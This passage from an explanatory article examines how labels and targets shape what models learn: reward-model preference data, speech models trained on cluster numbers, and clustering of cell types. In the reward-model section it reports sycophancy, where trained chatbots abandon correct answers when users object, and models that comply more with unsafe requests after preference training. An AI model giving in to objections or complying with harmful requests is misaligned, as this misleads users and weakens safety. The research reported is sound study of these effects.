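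These conflicts don't necessarily show that the groups have different values. The Reddit labels come from upvotes, and Movva and colleagues kept a pair only if the winning comment had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the loser. A reader who upvotes a joke may still want a serious answer to her own question. In PRISM, annotators ranked four answers, but the researchers used only the top and bottom ones, which probably favours features that separate very good answers from very bad ones. To find out whether the groups disagree, researchers would have to show both the same answers and ask them the same question.

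### Flipping a thousand labels

Movva and colleagues tested one of their findings by changing the labels. In Chatbot Arena, the strongest feature marked pairs where one answer refused a request and the other complied, often with sexual or otherwise harmful content. Voters usually chose the answer that complied. The researchers swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 pairs with the largest values of this feature, then trained a small reward model on the modified data.

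With the original labels, the model scored 8.9% on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. With 1,000 labels flipped, it scored 46.2%, and its scores in other areas, including mathematics and instruction following, stayed within the original model's margin of error. This shows that the labels identified using the feature affect what a reward model learns, which is much stronger evidence than a correlation.

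Most of the voters would probably have confirmed their choices if asked, so in flipping the labels the researchers were replacing the voters' standard with their own rather than correcting errors in the ordinary sense. When they recalculated Chatbot Arena's ratings with the flipped labels, 16 of 30 models moved by at least 50 points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112.

### Scoring every one-word answer

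Analysts can also study a reward model without its training data. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten public reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each answer was a single token, which is a word or piece of text that a language model handles as a unit. The paper tested every token in each model's vocabulary, about 128,000 for models built on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Google's Gemma 2. All the answers respond to the same prompt, so the free constant in Bradley–Terry scores can't affect their ranking.

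Of two models from the same developer, the one built on Gemma ranked "LOVE" highest and the one built on Llama ranked "freedom" highest. The Gemma model's lowest-ranked tokens were mostly slurs and words for violence, while the Llama model's included many fragments of computer code.

The researchers then had the models rank several thousand people, things and concepts from a website where volunteers choose between pairs of them. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.55, meaning they put roughly 78% of pairs in the same order. The average correlation between a model and the volunteers was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, while ArmoRM, one of the models used to re-score UltraFeedback, ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first. The volunteers don't represent the public, and reward models are rarely trained on such short answers, so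 the low agreement with people is weaker evidence of a fault than the models' disagreement with one another.

Changing "greatest" to "worst" in the question did not simply reverse the ranking. Many tokens scored badly on both questions, and evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both. When the question asked for the best thing, scores differed more between mildly and strongly positive words than between mildly and strongly negative ones. When it asked for the worst thing, the reverse was true on average, but only five of the ten models showed this clearly.

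Christian and colleagues suggest that asking annotators to pick the better answer rather than the worse one may leave reward models less sensitive to differences among bad answers. They did not test this by changing the question annotators were asked. HH-RLHF could provide a partial test, because the annotators for its harmlessness data picked the worse answer.

Most of the models also scored common words higher than rare ones, even for "worst". The researchers suspect this comes from pretraining, when a language model first learns to predict text and so learns which words are common.

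The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th, but the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The researchers suggest that harmlessness data may have taught the models to associate names of groups with rejected answers. The uneven use of words like "Muslim" and "Jewish" in HH-RLHF fits that explanation, but developers document their training data too poorly to confirm it.

### Separating the labels from the base model

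A reward model usually starts as a language model already trained on a vast amount of text. To measure what it keeps from that training, Christian, Thompson and colleagues trained reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical preference data and settings (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026). They compared how each ranked words for individual achievement, such as "success", and words for relationships, such as "friends".

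The Llama model favoured achievement and the Gemma model favoured relationships. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. It took roughly 100,000 pairs from another dataset to remove most of it, and even then models built on Alibaba's Qwen differed from the other two. The pretrained Llama and Gemma models showed the same pattern in the probabilities they gave to words about achievement and relationships, before any preference training.

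The preference data probably contained few pairs that bore on love versus freedom. Where the labels don't constrain the scores, training is unlikely to change much of what the reward model inherited from its base model. An analyst who finds that one reward model scores "freedom" highest therefore can't conclude that its annotators valued freedom. Training a second reward model from a different base model on the same labels provides a partial check, since the labels alone can't explain a difference between the two. A shared preference is harder to trace, because the base models may have learned it from similar text.

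The opposite experiment keeps the base model and the answers fixed and changes the labels. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) does this with Dolci, the preference dataset behind the open Olmo 3 models. In nearly half of Dolci's 260,000 pairs, a large model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the chosen answer and a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, wrote the rejected answer, and nobody judged either.

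Blank and colleagues measured how often a chatbot abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. The rate was about 12% before preference training, 35% after DPO on these pairs, and 0.6% after DPO with the labels reversed. Reversing the labels also trains the chatbot towards much weaker answers, but all the chatbots had first answered the test questions correctly, so ignorance doesn't explain the difference.

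Reading the pairs would not have revealed the problem. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. Blank and colleagues also used a method that compares internal activations to find the pairs most responsible for the behaviour, but removing 60,000 of them did not reduce it. Their explanation starts from the reward that best fits such labels, which, up to a constant, is

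reward(y) = log(p_large(y) / p_small(y))

where p_large(y) and p_small(y) are the probabilities that the large and small models would write answer y. Training rewards whatever distinguishes the two writers, and Qwen3-32B gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 chatbots trained on different pairs of writers, the logarithm of this ratio accounted for 76% of the variation in how often the chatbots gave in.

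### An audit that builds its own clusters

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, searched Dolci for behaviours that a model might pick up from it, then trained models to check. They used a sparse autoencoder with about 65,000 features on a language model's internal activations. With so many features, individual ones can be very narrow, so they combined features that tend to occur together into 814 clusters. They also sorted the preference pairs into 512 groups by the content of their answers, then looked for groups in which the chosen answers had an unusually large or small amount of some feature cluster.

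They clustered the pairs without using the labels. Grouping pairs by how the chosen answer differed from the rejected one would have made the test circular, because every group would show a consistent difference by construction. They instead added the two answers' feature activity together, so a pair in which a refusal won can be in the same cluster as one in which a refusal lost. They also compared each cluster with the rest of the dataset, because a longer answer has more chances to activate any feature, and chosen answers may be longer across the whole dataset. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that, before filtering, the chosen answer was more than 500 tokens longer in about a fifth of the model's preference pairs.

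The predicted shifts in broad answer features explained 90% of the variation in how the model's answers to Dolci prompts changed after DPO. A second version of the method, which clustered prompt features and looked for effects specific to certain requests, explained 58%. The audit found pairs that rewarded compliance with unsafe requests, and after training the model refused fewer harmful requests, as well as fewer harmless ones.

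The numbers 814 and 512 are still choices, as are the thresholds for counting a feature as present. Bhalla and colleagues kept only effects with the same direction in both halves of the data, which guards against chance findings. But both halves used the same clusters, so the check can't show whether 200 clusters would have produced the same list of behaviours.

The audit's results on sycophancy also differ from those of Blank and colleagues. Bhalla and colleagues found a small cluster of physics questions with sycophantic chosen answers but little evidence of sycophancy elsewhere in Dolci, and DPO barely changed their model's overall sycophancy score. The two teams used different tests, and a model can become more likely to give in to objections without flattering users more. The signal Blank and colleagues describe is also spread across many ordinary pairs, so a search for distinctive clusters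 could easily miss it.

### Distinctions that the records leave out

Interpretability tools can find regularities that connect answers to labels, including unintended ones, but not a distinction that no one recorded and that didn't affect the choices. Some Arena voters may have chosen an unsafe answer because they wanted its content, and others because the refusal was preachy. If both groups voted the same way on the same pairs, any method that uses only the votes would give the same result regardless of how many voters were in each group.

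With more varied answers, researchers can sometimes tell such explanations apart. Movva and colleagues removed every Arena pair that contained an explicit refusal and found that voters still preferred sexual content, so a dislike of refusals can't be the whole reason. But GPT-4 didn't judge safety when it rated the answers in UltraFeedback, so no analysis of those ratings can recover safety judgments.

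Researchers can learn more from preference labels when the dataset also records who gave them or which models wrote the answers. Community Alignment identifies its annotators, so Movva and colleagues could estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs to lists, against the overall trend. Blank and colleagues knew which models wrote the answers in Dolci, so they could trace sycophancy in the data to those models. They lacked this information for the preference data behind Tülu 3, an earlier open model, and couldn't do the same calculation.

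## Speech models trained to predict cluster numbers

Many speech models learn to predict targets that their developers compute from untranscribed recordings, whereas preference labels usually start with the judgment of a person or a model such as GPT-4. The developers then adapt the speech model to a task such as transcription, using a smaller set of labelled speech. In HuBERT, a widely used model of this kind, each target is the number of the cluster to which an algorithm has assigned a short slice of sound.

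Researchers must choose what to cluster and how many clusters to make. They have varied both while keeping the network the same, so speech is an unusually direct test of how much these choices matter.

### From audio to cluster numbers

Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, started with 960 hours of English audiobooks. They described each short frame of audio with 39 numbers: 13 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarise the broad shape of the sound's spectrum, and the first and second rates of change of each. They then sorted the frames into 100 clusters with k-means, which works as follows:

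1. Pick K starting points, called centres.
2. Assign every frame to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of the frames assigned to it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments stop changing.

Each repetition lowers the total squared distance between the frames and their centres or leaves it unchanged. The result depends on the starting points, so Hsu and colleagues tried 20 random starts. The result also depends on K, because the algorithm returns K clusters whether or not the data contain K natural groups.

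The network receives the raw audio with parts of it hidden. During training, 8% of its 20-millisecond frames, picked at random, become starting points, and each hides ten frames in a row. This covers a little over half of a recording. The network has to predict the cluster number z of every hidden frame t from the audio that remains, and training minimises

loss = −(sum over hidden frames t of log p(z_t | visible audio))

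After training the network for 250,000 updates, Hsu and colleagues clustered the activations from the sixth of its twelve layers into 500 groups. They then trained a second network from scratch to predict the new cluster numbers. Developers can repeat this process as often as they like.

Hiding the audio was essential when the labels were poor. With 100 MFCC clusters as the target, a network trained to predict only hidden frames later got 17.9% of words wrong in a transcription test, while one trained to predict only visible frames got 96.4% wrong. A network can predict the labels of visible frames by learning to reproduce k-means, but for hidden frames it has to work out what sound probably belongs there, which requires some knowledge of how speech unfolds. With labels from a speech recogniser trained on transcripts, the difference nearly vanished, with error rates of 10.4% after training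 on hidden frames and 9.8% after training on visible ones.

### Measuring agreement with phonemes

A phoneme is a class of sounds that distinguishes words in a language, such as /p/ and /b/ in "pat" and "bat". To compare clusters with speech sounds, Hsu and colleagues used a speech recogniser to align transcripts with the audio, which gave every frame a phonetic label. They then calculated three measures:

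- Phone purity is the share of frames that would get the right phonetic label if every cluster took the label most common in it.
- Cluster purity is the share of frames that fall in the cluster most common for their phonetic label.
- Phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI) is the share of uncertainty about the phonetic label that knowing the cluster removes.

If H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty, then

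PNMI = 1 − H(phone | cluster) / H(phone)

Suppose a recording has four frames of "s" and four of "a". One cluster contains three "s" frames and one "a" frame, and the other contains one "s" frame and three "a" frames. Phone purity and cluster purity are both 0.75, and PNMI is 0.19. If every frame had its own cluster, phone purity and PNMI would both be 1, even though no frames had been grouped together. Cluster purity would fall to 0.25. Hsu and colleagues therefore warn against comparing phone purity between clusterings of different sizes, and PNMI has the same weakness.

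The larger number of clusters alone can't explain the improvement between rounds. With 100 clusters, PNMI was about 0.25 for MFCCs and 0.58 for the first network's sixth layer. Going from 100 to 500 clusters raised the MFCC score only to 0.29.

Hsu and colleagues also repeated the clustering ten times for each setting and found that PNMI hardly changed. The clusterings therefore matched phonemes about equally well, but the boundaries between clusters could still have differed from run to run.

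### Why the last layers got worse

Hsu and colleagues clustered the outputs of each layer of the first-round network. The clusters matched phonemes best around the sixth layer and much less well in the last few. In the second-round network, the match generally improved towards the last layers. They suggest that the last layers of the first network had learned to imitate the poor labels it was trained on. Those layers have to produce MFCC cluster numbers, which match phonemes badly, so phoneme information from earlier layers may be of little use there.

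Later experiments support this explanation. In *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, Huo and Dunbar (2025) trained two rounds of HuBERT with its usual loss and two with the loss from wav2vec 2.0, an earlier speech model that learns its own codes during training. That loss trains the network to pick the correct code from a set that includes wrong ones. With either loss, phoneme information fell steeply after the ninth layer in the first round but not in the second. A wav2vec 2.0 model trained for as many updates as both rounds combined still resembled the first-round networks, so longer training wasn't the cause.

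### The same network with different targets

*Exploring Prediction Targets in Masked Pre-Training for Speech Foundation Models* (2024) kept HuBERT's architecture and training audio fixed and varied the target. The researchers then froze each network and trained small models on a weighted mix of its layers to recognise phonemes, identify speakers and separate overlapping voices. Most of the targets below come from clustering the ninth layer of a second-round network. The last column shows how many decibels the separated speech improved by (higher is better).

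| Target | Phoneme error | Speakers identified | Speech separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, 500 clusters (the usual choice) | 4.72% | 81.82% | 9.59 |
| Layer 3, 500 clusters | 5.99% | 83.30% | 9.77 |
| Layer 9, 100 clusters | 4.78% | 83.70% | 9.66 |
| Layer 9, 25,000 clusters | 3.90% | 81.32% | 9.64 |
| Layer 9, 500 clusters and one level of finer tokens | 4.53% | 83.06% | 9.66 |
| Layer 9, 500 clusters and three levels of finer tokens | 7.11% | 76.32% | 9.92 |
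| Five layers at once, 500 clusters each | 4.49% | 82.37% | 9.79 |

Clustering layer 3 instead of layer 9 made phoneme recognition worse and the other two tasks better. Earlier layers keep more of the speaker's voice and the acoustic detail, so their clusters probably do too. The 1.5-point gain in speaker identification could be partly chance, because the paper gives a single figure per target and accuracy on this task varied by as much as 2.7 points with the number of clusters, in no clear pattern. But speaker identification accuracy did fall steadily when the clusters came from layers 5, 7 and 9 instead of layer 3.

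The number of clusters has a clearer effect on phoneme error, which fell with every increase from 100 clusters to 25,000, although English has only about 40 phonemes. The researchers attribute this to coarticulation, the way neighbouring sounds change each other. The "k" in "key" differs from the "k" in "coo", and a fine clustering can give them different numbers. The network has to use the surrounding sounds to predict the right number.

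The first finer token approximates the difference between the frame and its cluster, and each later token approximates what still remains. One level of these tokens helped with all three tasks. With three levels, phoneme error rose to 7.11% while speech separation improved, presumably because the later tokens describe background noise and other details that matter for separating voices but not for recognising words.

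A small set of targets can also work well. *Pushing the Limits of Unsupervised Unit Discovery for SSL Speech Representation* (2023) trained a network on 40 targets, one for silence and 39 resembling phonemes. The network made 11% to 13% fewer word errors than HuBERT on the two test sets. Targets that took neighbouring sounds into account worked even better, which fits the coarticulation explanation. Re-clustering a network's activations improves HuBERT but made this model worse.

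### Starting from an untrained network

The same 2024 experiments also suggest that the first target matters less than one might expect. Instead of MFCCs, the researchers clustered the activations of an untrained network with random weights. After six rounds of clustering and retraining, phoneme error was 5.11%, compared with 4.72% after three rounds starting from MFCCs. The first round from MFCCs had an error of 8.68%, and ordinary spectral features with no pretraining had 82%.

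The researchers conclude that different starting points still lead to different final results. Starting with the untrained network gave the best speech separation of the three starting points (9.92) and the worst speaker identification (79.99%). The log-mel spectrogram, which records the energy in each frequency band in more detail than MFCCs do, came between the other two on phonemes and separation.

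### Codes from a fixed random projection

BEST-RQ does without clustering altogether. Chiu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Random-Projection Quantizer for Speech Recognition*, fill a matrix A with random numbers and draw a codebook of 8,192 random vectors c_i. Neither ever changes. If x is the list of numbers that describes a short stretch of audio, its target is the number of the nearest code:

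y = the i that minimises ‖norm(c_i) − norm(Ax)‖

Here norm rescales a vector to length 1, so only its direction matters. In the main experiment, x has 320 numbers and Ax has 16. As in HuBERT, the network receives audio with parts hidden and predicts the codes of those parts.

Chiu and colleagues compared the random codes with codes from two trained compressors, which learn to turn audio into codes and rebuild the audio from them. They used each set of codes both as the only input to a small speech recogniser and as the target for pretraining a large network that they later adapted to transcription.

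| Source of the codes | Word error with codes as input | Word error with codes as pretraining target |
|---|---|---|
| Random projection | 57.9% | 1.6% |
| Trained linear compressor | 60.9% | 1.6% |
| Trained transformer compressor | 17.6% | 1.6% |

The columns describe very different recognisers, so only comparisons within a column are informative. The random codes are far worse than the transformer codes as input, because the recogniser can't recover anything they leave out. As targets, the two are equally good, since the network still receives the audio itself and the codes only determine what it is trained to predict. The transformer codes were better targets when Chiu and colleagues pretrained on a small part of the audio, but this advantage disappeared as they added more.

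Other settings can matter more than the details of the codebook. *Open Implementation and Study of BEST-RQ for Speech Processing* (Whetten, Parcollet and colleagues, 2024), an independent reimplementation, found no consistent difference between 1,024 and 8,192 codes. Hiding more of the audio reduced word error from about 35% to 20%.

### Random boundaries are not random labels

The matrix and codebook are random, but once they're fixed, the same sound always gets the same code, and similar sounds tend to share one. Suppose two similar frames point in the directions 30° and 35° after projection, and a very different frame points at 100°. With codes at 10° and 70°, the boundary lies at 40°, so the similar frames share a code and the third gets the other code. With codes at 15° and 51°, the boundary lies at 33°, so the similar frames get different codes. The position of the boundary is arbitrary,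 but in both cases the code carries information about the sound.

Labels drawn by lot for each frame would say nothing about it. The lowest average loss that any network can reach on new recordings is

H(code | visible audio) = H(code) − I(code; visible audio)

where I is the information that the visible audio provides about the hidden frame's code. For labels drawn by lot, I is zero. With 8,192 equally likely codes, the loss could never fall below log(8,192), or about 9.0, however well the network understood speech. A network might memorise such labels for its training recordings, as the image networks did with CIFAR-10 classes that researchers had split at random. For projected codes, I is above zero because the surrounding speech limits which sounds are likely to come next. Learning those limits is what lowers the loss.

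The formula also suggests why some random codebooks work better than others. If nearly all frames fall under a few codes, H(code) is small and the model has little to predict. Chiu and colleagues found that pretraining worked better when each batch of audio used more of the codebook, and that this varied with the random seed.

*Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when part of a target is assigned at random. The experiment uses S-JEPA, another speech model, whose soft targets give each frame a probability for each of 100 clusters. It kept the most likely cluster and its probability but shuffled the remaining probabilities among the other clusters, separately for every frame. A probe's accuracy at identifying speech sounds then fell by 1.55, 0.12 and 1.07 percentage points in three training runs. Information about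 fast changes in the spectrum also fell.

The losses are small, probably because the most likely cluster was still correct. They could come from the missing information or from the noise that shuffling adds to training. Spreading the remaining probability evenly over the other clusters could help distinguish these explanations, because it would remove the information without adding noise. In the one run that He and colleagues continued with ordinary targets, an accuracy gap of 1.77 points remained after another 100,000 updates.

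### Later versions of BEST-RQ

Several groups have tried to make BEST-RQ less dependent on its random draw. *Enhancing BEST-RQ Pseudo-Label Quality through Online Refinement for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes three changes. The first replaces the random matrix with the directions along which the audio features vary most. The second repeatedly moves each code during training to the average of the frames assigned to it, which is the k-means update. The third adds a second codebook, adjusted so that frames with similar activations in the network's middle layers get similar codes. Word error on a difficult test set fell from 10.1% to 9.5%, then 9.2%, then 8.8%. The starting figure came from the best of five random seeds, so the improvement over an average seed would probably be larger.

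With the first two changes, a single codebook did as well as six fixed random ones. Codebooks from six random starts also ended up much more alike, with an average distance between them of 0.25 instead of 0.99. The target now depended mainly on the audio rather than on the random start, but the method had also brought back much of the clustering that BEST-RQ was designed to avoid.

Khan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning*, kept the codebooks random but trained one network on four at once, giving more weight to those it predicted worst. The average word error rate across five languages was 9.3% with one codebook, 8.9% with four weighted equally and 8.4% with their method. Most of the difference came from Portuguese, which had only 161 hours of transcribed speech and improved from 20.8% to 17.7%. English, with 4,000 hours, improved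 from 8.0% to 7.7%. The choice of target therefore seems to matter most when there is little labelled data to make up for a poor target.

Other versions apply the random projection to richer input than the raw spectrum. *BiRQ* (2025) uses the network's own middle layers and adds codes from the raw input to keep training stable. Xu and colleagues tested it under their own conditions and found a modest improvement, from 10.1% to 9.8%. *Spark-Audio 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes codes computed from a speech recogniser already trained on transcripts in many languages. Any phoneme information in a model trained on those codes could come partly from the transcripts.

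### What survives a change of target

The tests on frozen networks combine all the layers, so they can't show whether a new target moves information from one layer to another. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, trained probes on every layer of HuBERT at many points during training. After 250,000 updates, phonemes were easiest to read from layer 5 when the targets were MFCC clusters, and from layer 9 when the targets were clusters of the first network's activations. The architecture and loss were the same in both rounds, so the target is the likely cause, although there was only one training run per round.

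Probes always recovered absolute pitch best from the first layer. They could already find the boundaries between speech sounds fairly well after only 100 updates, scoring at least 0.65 out of 1, and the score rose only to 0.76 by the end of training, while phoneme identification rose from 0.18 to 0.76. Boundaries can still be found when the target changes largely because they are sudden changes in the sound, which even a barely trained network passes on. Finding them is therefore weak evidence that the network learned them from either target.

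Huo and Dunbar found that with each round of re-clustering, the final layers contained less information about the speaker and more about words. They say this may be because developers usually keep only the MFCCs that reflect what someone says more than who says it, and because each training clip contains a single speaker, so the network never has to compare voices. The second round also had five times as many clusters as the first, but that probably isn't the main cause, since in the 2024 experiments phoneme error was nearly the same for 100 and 500 clusters of layer 9.

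The experiments show that a HuBERT-style network learns accessible phoneme information from a wide range of targets. Phoneme error was between 3.9% and 7.2% in all the fully trained versions, far below the 82% for untrained spectral features. The target affects which layer is best for reading phonemes and how much speaker and acoustic detail remains. A finding that "layer 9 represents phonemes" therefore reflects HuBERT's second-round labels as well as speech.

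### Did the model discover phonemes?

HuBERT learns without transcripts, but the evidence is against saying that it discovered phonemes, if that means its clusters are phonemes. Even with 500 clusters from the first network's sixth layer, knowing the cluster left about 31% of the uncertainty about the phonetic label. *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling* (2023) finds that clusters correspond much more closely to phonemes than to speakers, but that the same phoneme gets different clusters in different contexts. Clustering also doesn't cleanly separate what someone says from who says it. *Estimating the Completeness of Discrete Speech Units* (Yeh and Tang, 2024) finds that HuBERT's cluster numbers still contain speaker information, and that the detail clustering discards still contains phonetic information.

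A more modest claim is that the network's activations distinguish phonemes, whether or not the clusters correspond to them. This is hard to test because phonemic differences usually coincide with acoustic ones. *Probing self-supervised speech models for phonetic and phonemic information* (Martin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) uses a case where they don't. The "p" in "speak" is the same phoneme as the "p" in "peak", but it lacks the puff of air that follows the "p" in "peak" and sounds much like the "b" in "beak".

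Probes could read both groupings from HuBERT almost perfectly. But they also worked on a version trained on sounds other than speech, and did better than chance on an untrained one. Martin and colleagues attribute part of the success to the network's size, since projecting audio into many random dimensions makes distinctions easier for a probe to find. When they kept only the activations' main directions of variation, the speech-trained network did best, so speech training makes these distinctions more prominent. The recordings came from a single speaker, whose pronunciation may have made the phonemic grouping easier than usual.

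The strongest recent evidence concerns relations between sounds. [d] and [t] differ in voicing, the vibration of the vocal folds, and so do [b] and [p]. In *[b] = [d] - [t] + [p]*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested whether taking the activations for [d], subtracting those for [t] and adding those for [p] gives something close to [b]. The result had to be more similar to [b] than other sounds typically are, though less similar than another recording of [b]. This held for 94% of such cases in HuBERT's last layer and 19% with MFCCs. The test is fairly lenient because [p] already resembles [b], but the poor MFCC result shows that passing isn't automatic.

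On recordings from 95 other languages, HuBERT's success rate fell to 45%, while WavLM, a related model that also trains on cluster numbers, reached 93%. HuBERT was trained only on English, so some of the structure it learned may be specific to English sounds. When Choi and colleagues added more of the voicing difference to the activations and converted them back into audio, the sound became gradually more voiced. This suggests that the network learned something closer to graded phonetic features than to separate phoneme categories, though a probe can build those categories from the features.

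All these checks depend on knowing the phonemes of English. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Phonetic and Lexical Discovery of a Canine Language using HuBERT*, trained HuBERT on more than 20 hours of dog sounds, sorted its activations into 50 clusters, and called the clusters phonemes. They chose 50 by comparing how tightly different numbers of clusters fitted the data, but k-means, once set to that number, would have returned 50 clusters for any recording. Two students who listened to samples judged 16 of the 50 to be noise. The students could say whether two clips sounded alike, but no one knows which differences in sound matter to dogs.

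## Cell types defined by clustering gene expression

Biologists use clustering to find kinds of cells, much as speech researchers use it to find units of sound. HuBERT's clusters only had to work as training targets, but a biologist who names a cluster "B cells" is claiming that its members are one kind of cell. Other researchers then train classifiers to predict those names, or use the names to score new models.

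### From gene counts to cell names

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. The source record is a table with a row for every cell and a column for every gene. Many laboratories analyse it with Seurat, a free software package. Song, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ClusterDE*, describe its usual workflow:

1. Scale each cell's counts to a total of 10,000 and take logarithms.
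2. Keep the 2,000 genes that vary most between cells.
3. Reduce those genes to 30 main directions of variation.
4. Link each cell to its 20 nearest neighbours.
5. Divide the resulting network into densely linked groups. A setting called resolution controls how many there are.
6. Test each gene for a difference between the groups.

An analyst then names each cluster by comparing its distinctive genes, called markers, with what biologists already know. *Optimization of clustering parameters for single-cell RNA analysis using intrinsic goodness metrics* (Sciaraffa, Gagliano and colleagues, 2025) describes a map of the human liver made this way. The researchers who made the map found 20 clusters among 8,444 cells from five donors and named them by hand from a list of known RNA markers. Six of the clusters were hepatocytes, the main working cells of the liver.

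### How much the settings change the labels

The main alternative to Seurat is Scanpy, which offers nearly the same steps. Rich, Moses and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of package selection and versioning on single-cell RNA-seq analysis*, ran both packages with default settings on the same blood cells. The packages kept the same cells and normalised the counts identically, but then chose different sets of genes. The overlap between the sets was 0.22 (the number of genes in both divided by the number in at least one), so two sets of 2,000 genes would share about 720. The two sets of neighbours for a typical cell had an overlap of only 0.11.

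The two packages' final clusters had an adjusted Rand index of 0.53. This index measures how often two groupings agree on whether a pair of cells belongs together, scaled so that identical groupings score 1 and chance agreement scores 0. Much of the difference came from the packages' default settings. With matched settings and the same network of neighbours, their versions of the Leiden clustering algorithm gave identical clusters. Overall, switching packages changed the results about as much as discarding 95% of the sequencing data.

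Chance also affects the clusters. Leiden processes cells in random order, which can make clusters appear or disappear between runs, according to *scICER*. *Benchmarking computational methods for single-cell chromatin data analysis*, which covers a related kind of measurement, finds that on simple datasets, raising the resolution only adds random splits within the true groups.

The algorithms also find clusters where there are none. *Model-based dimensionality reduction for single-cell RNA-seq using generalized bilinear models* describes a table of five million random counts, all drawn from the same distribution. Seurat's default clustering algorithm divided the simulated cells in the table into nine clusters.

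Sciaraffa and colleagues tested 192 combinations of clustering settings on liver, muscle and kidney data and compared the results with existing annotations. Higher resolution improved accuracy, especially with fewer neighbours. Part of this improvement may come from how accuracy was measured, since a smaller cluster is more likely to contain a single annotated type, just as phone purity rises with the number of speech clusters. They also warn that most public cell labels come from clustering, which favours methods similar to the one that produced the labels. They recommend using labels from physically sorted cells, but the cell type names they used as ground truth for liver came from clusters.

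### One population, two "types"

The usual workflow uses the same gene counts to form the clusters and to test whether they differ, which statisticians call double dipping. *Post-clustering difference testing* (2022) points out that clustering forces a difference between the groups, so a significant result may reflect only the clustering.

A single gene is enough to show the effect. Draw 100 values from one normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and split them at their mean. The averages of the two halves differ by about 1.6, and the standard deviation within each half is only about 0.6. The usual test statistic is

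t = 1.6 / (0.6 × √(1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 13

Analysts normally treat a t-statistic above 2 as significant, but all the values here come from one population. The t-test is valid only if the groups were fixed without looking at the values, and splitting at the mean violates that condition. More data makes the false difference look more significant, because the statistic is about 1.3 times the square root of the number of values. With 10,000 cells, it would be about 130.

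Genes not used in the split can also look significant. If a second gene has a correlation of 0.3 with the first, its averages in the two halves differ by about 0.5 standard deviations, and t is about 2.5.

Testing a classifier on new data doesn't reveal the problem, because these labels follow a rule, unlike the randomly split CIFAR-10 labels. A classifier that has learned the cut will label every new value correctly if the analyst applies the same cut to them.

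Holding back some of the cells doesn't solve the problem either. Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, simulated a single population, clustered half of the observations, and assigned the other half to those clusters by their nearest neighbours. Tests on the second half alone still produced far too many small p-values. In the example above, if an analyst learned the cut from 50 values and applied it to 50 new ones, the new groups would also differ by about 1.6, because they were formed using the new values.

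### Tests that condition on the clusters

Gao and colleagues keep the clusters but compare the difference between their averages only with differences from datasets that would have produced the same two clusters. The p-value is the chance that such a dataset would show a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true averages were equal.

To calculate it, they shift the two clusters towards or away from each other and record the distances at which the algorithm would still find them. In one of their simulations, the clusters were 4 units apart. The algorithm would have found them at any distance of 2.8 or more, so the test compares 4 only with distances in that range.

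In the split normal distribution, moving the halves together by a few hundredths of a standard deviation usually pushes a value across the mean and changes the groups. The test would therefore compare the difference of 1.6 only with differences of about 1.57 or more, and 1.6 is not unusual among those.

The calculation assumes that the values are independent and normally distributed, with a known variance that is the same for every gene. Gene counts don't meet these assumptions, so analysts have to transform them first and estimate the variance. *Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering* adapts the approach to one gene at a time, as a search for marker genes requires. Conditioning can also leave little information for the test. *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence* (2025) adds randomness to the clustering step and reports that this makes the tests much more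 powerful.

### Splitting the counts instead of the cells

*Inference after latent variable estimation for single-cell RNA sequencing data* (Neufeld, Gao and colleagues, 2022) proposes count splitting, which divides each cell's counts between two tables. One way is to toss a coin for every RNA molecule, so that a count of 10 might become 6 in one table and 4 in the other. The analyst clusters the cells with the first table and tests the genes with the second. Because every cell appears in both tables, the analyst never has to assign new cells to old clusters.

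This works if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, because the two tables are then independent, and chance fluctuations that shaped the clusters don't carry over into the test. With a fair coin, the covariance between a gene's two counts is

covariance = ¼ × (variance of the original count − its mean)

A Poisson count has a variance equal to its mean, so the covariance between the two tables is zero. If a gene has a mean of 4 and a variance of 12, the covariance is 2 and the correlation is 0.5. Clusters based on the first table will then tend to differ in the second.

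Some of that extra variance may be real. For example, cells of the same type can differ in how close they are to dividing, and this difference would appear in both tables. Count splitting could then correctly show that average expression differs between two clusters, even if no biologist would call them two types. It guards against mistaking noise for a difference, but it doesn't test whether the cells form separate groups or vary continuously.

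In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) tried both remedies, count splitting and conditioning, on 1,000 monocytes, a kind of white blood cell, that a machine had sorted by a surface protein. They left out the most variable genes, so that p-values from a valid test should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. The usual method's p-values were the least even. Count splitting did better, but its p-values were still too small. Conditioning produced p-values that were reasonably close to even, but slightly different ways of building the dataset made its results much worse.

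Conditioning also limits which clustering algorithms can be used. Neufeld and colleagues know of no workable version of it for algorithms that cluster a network of neighbours, such as Seurat's.

### A comparison dataset with one cell type

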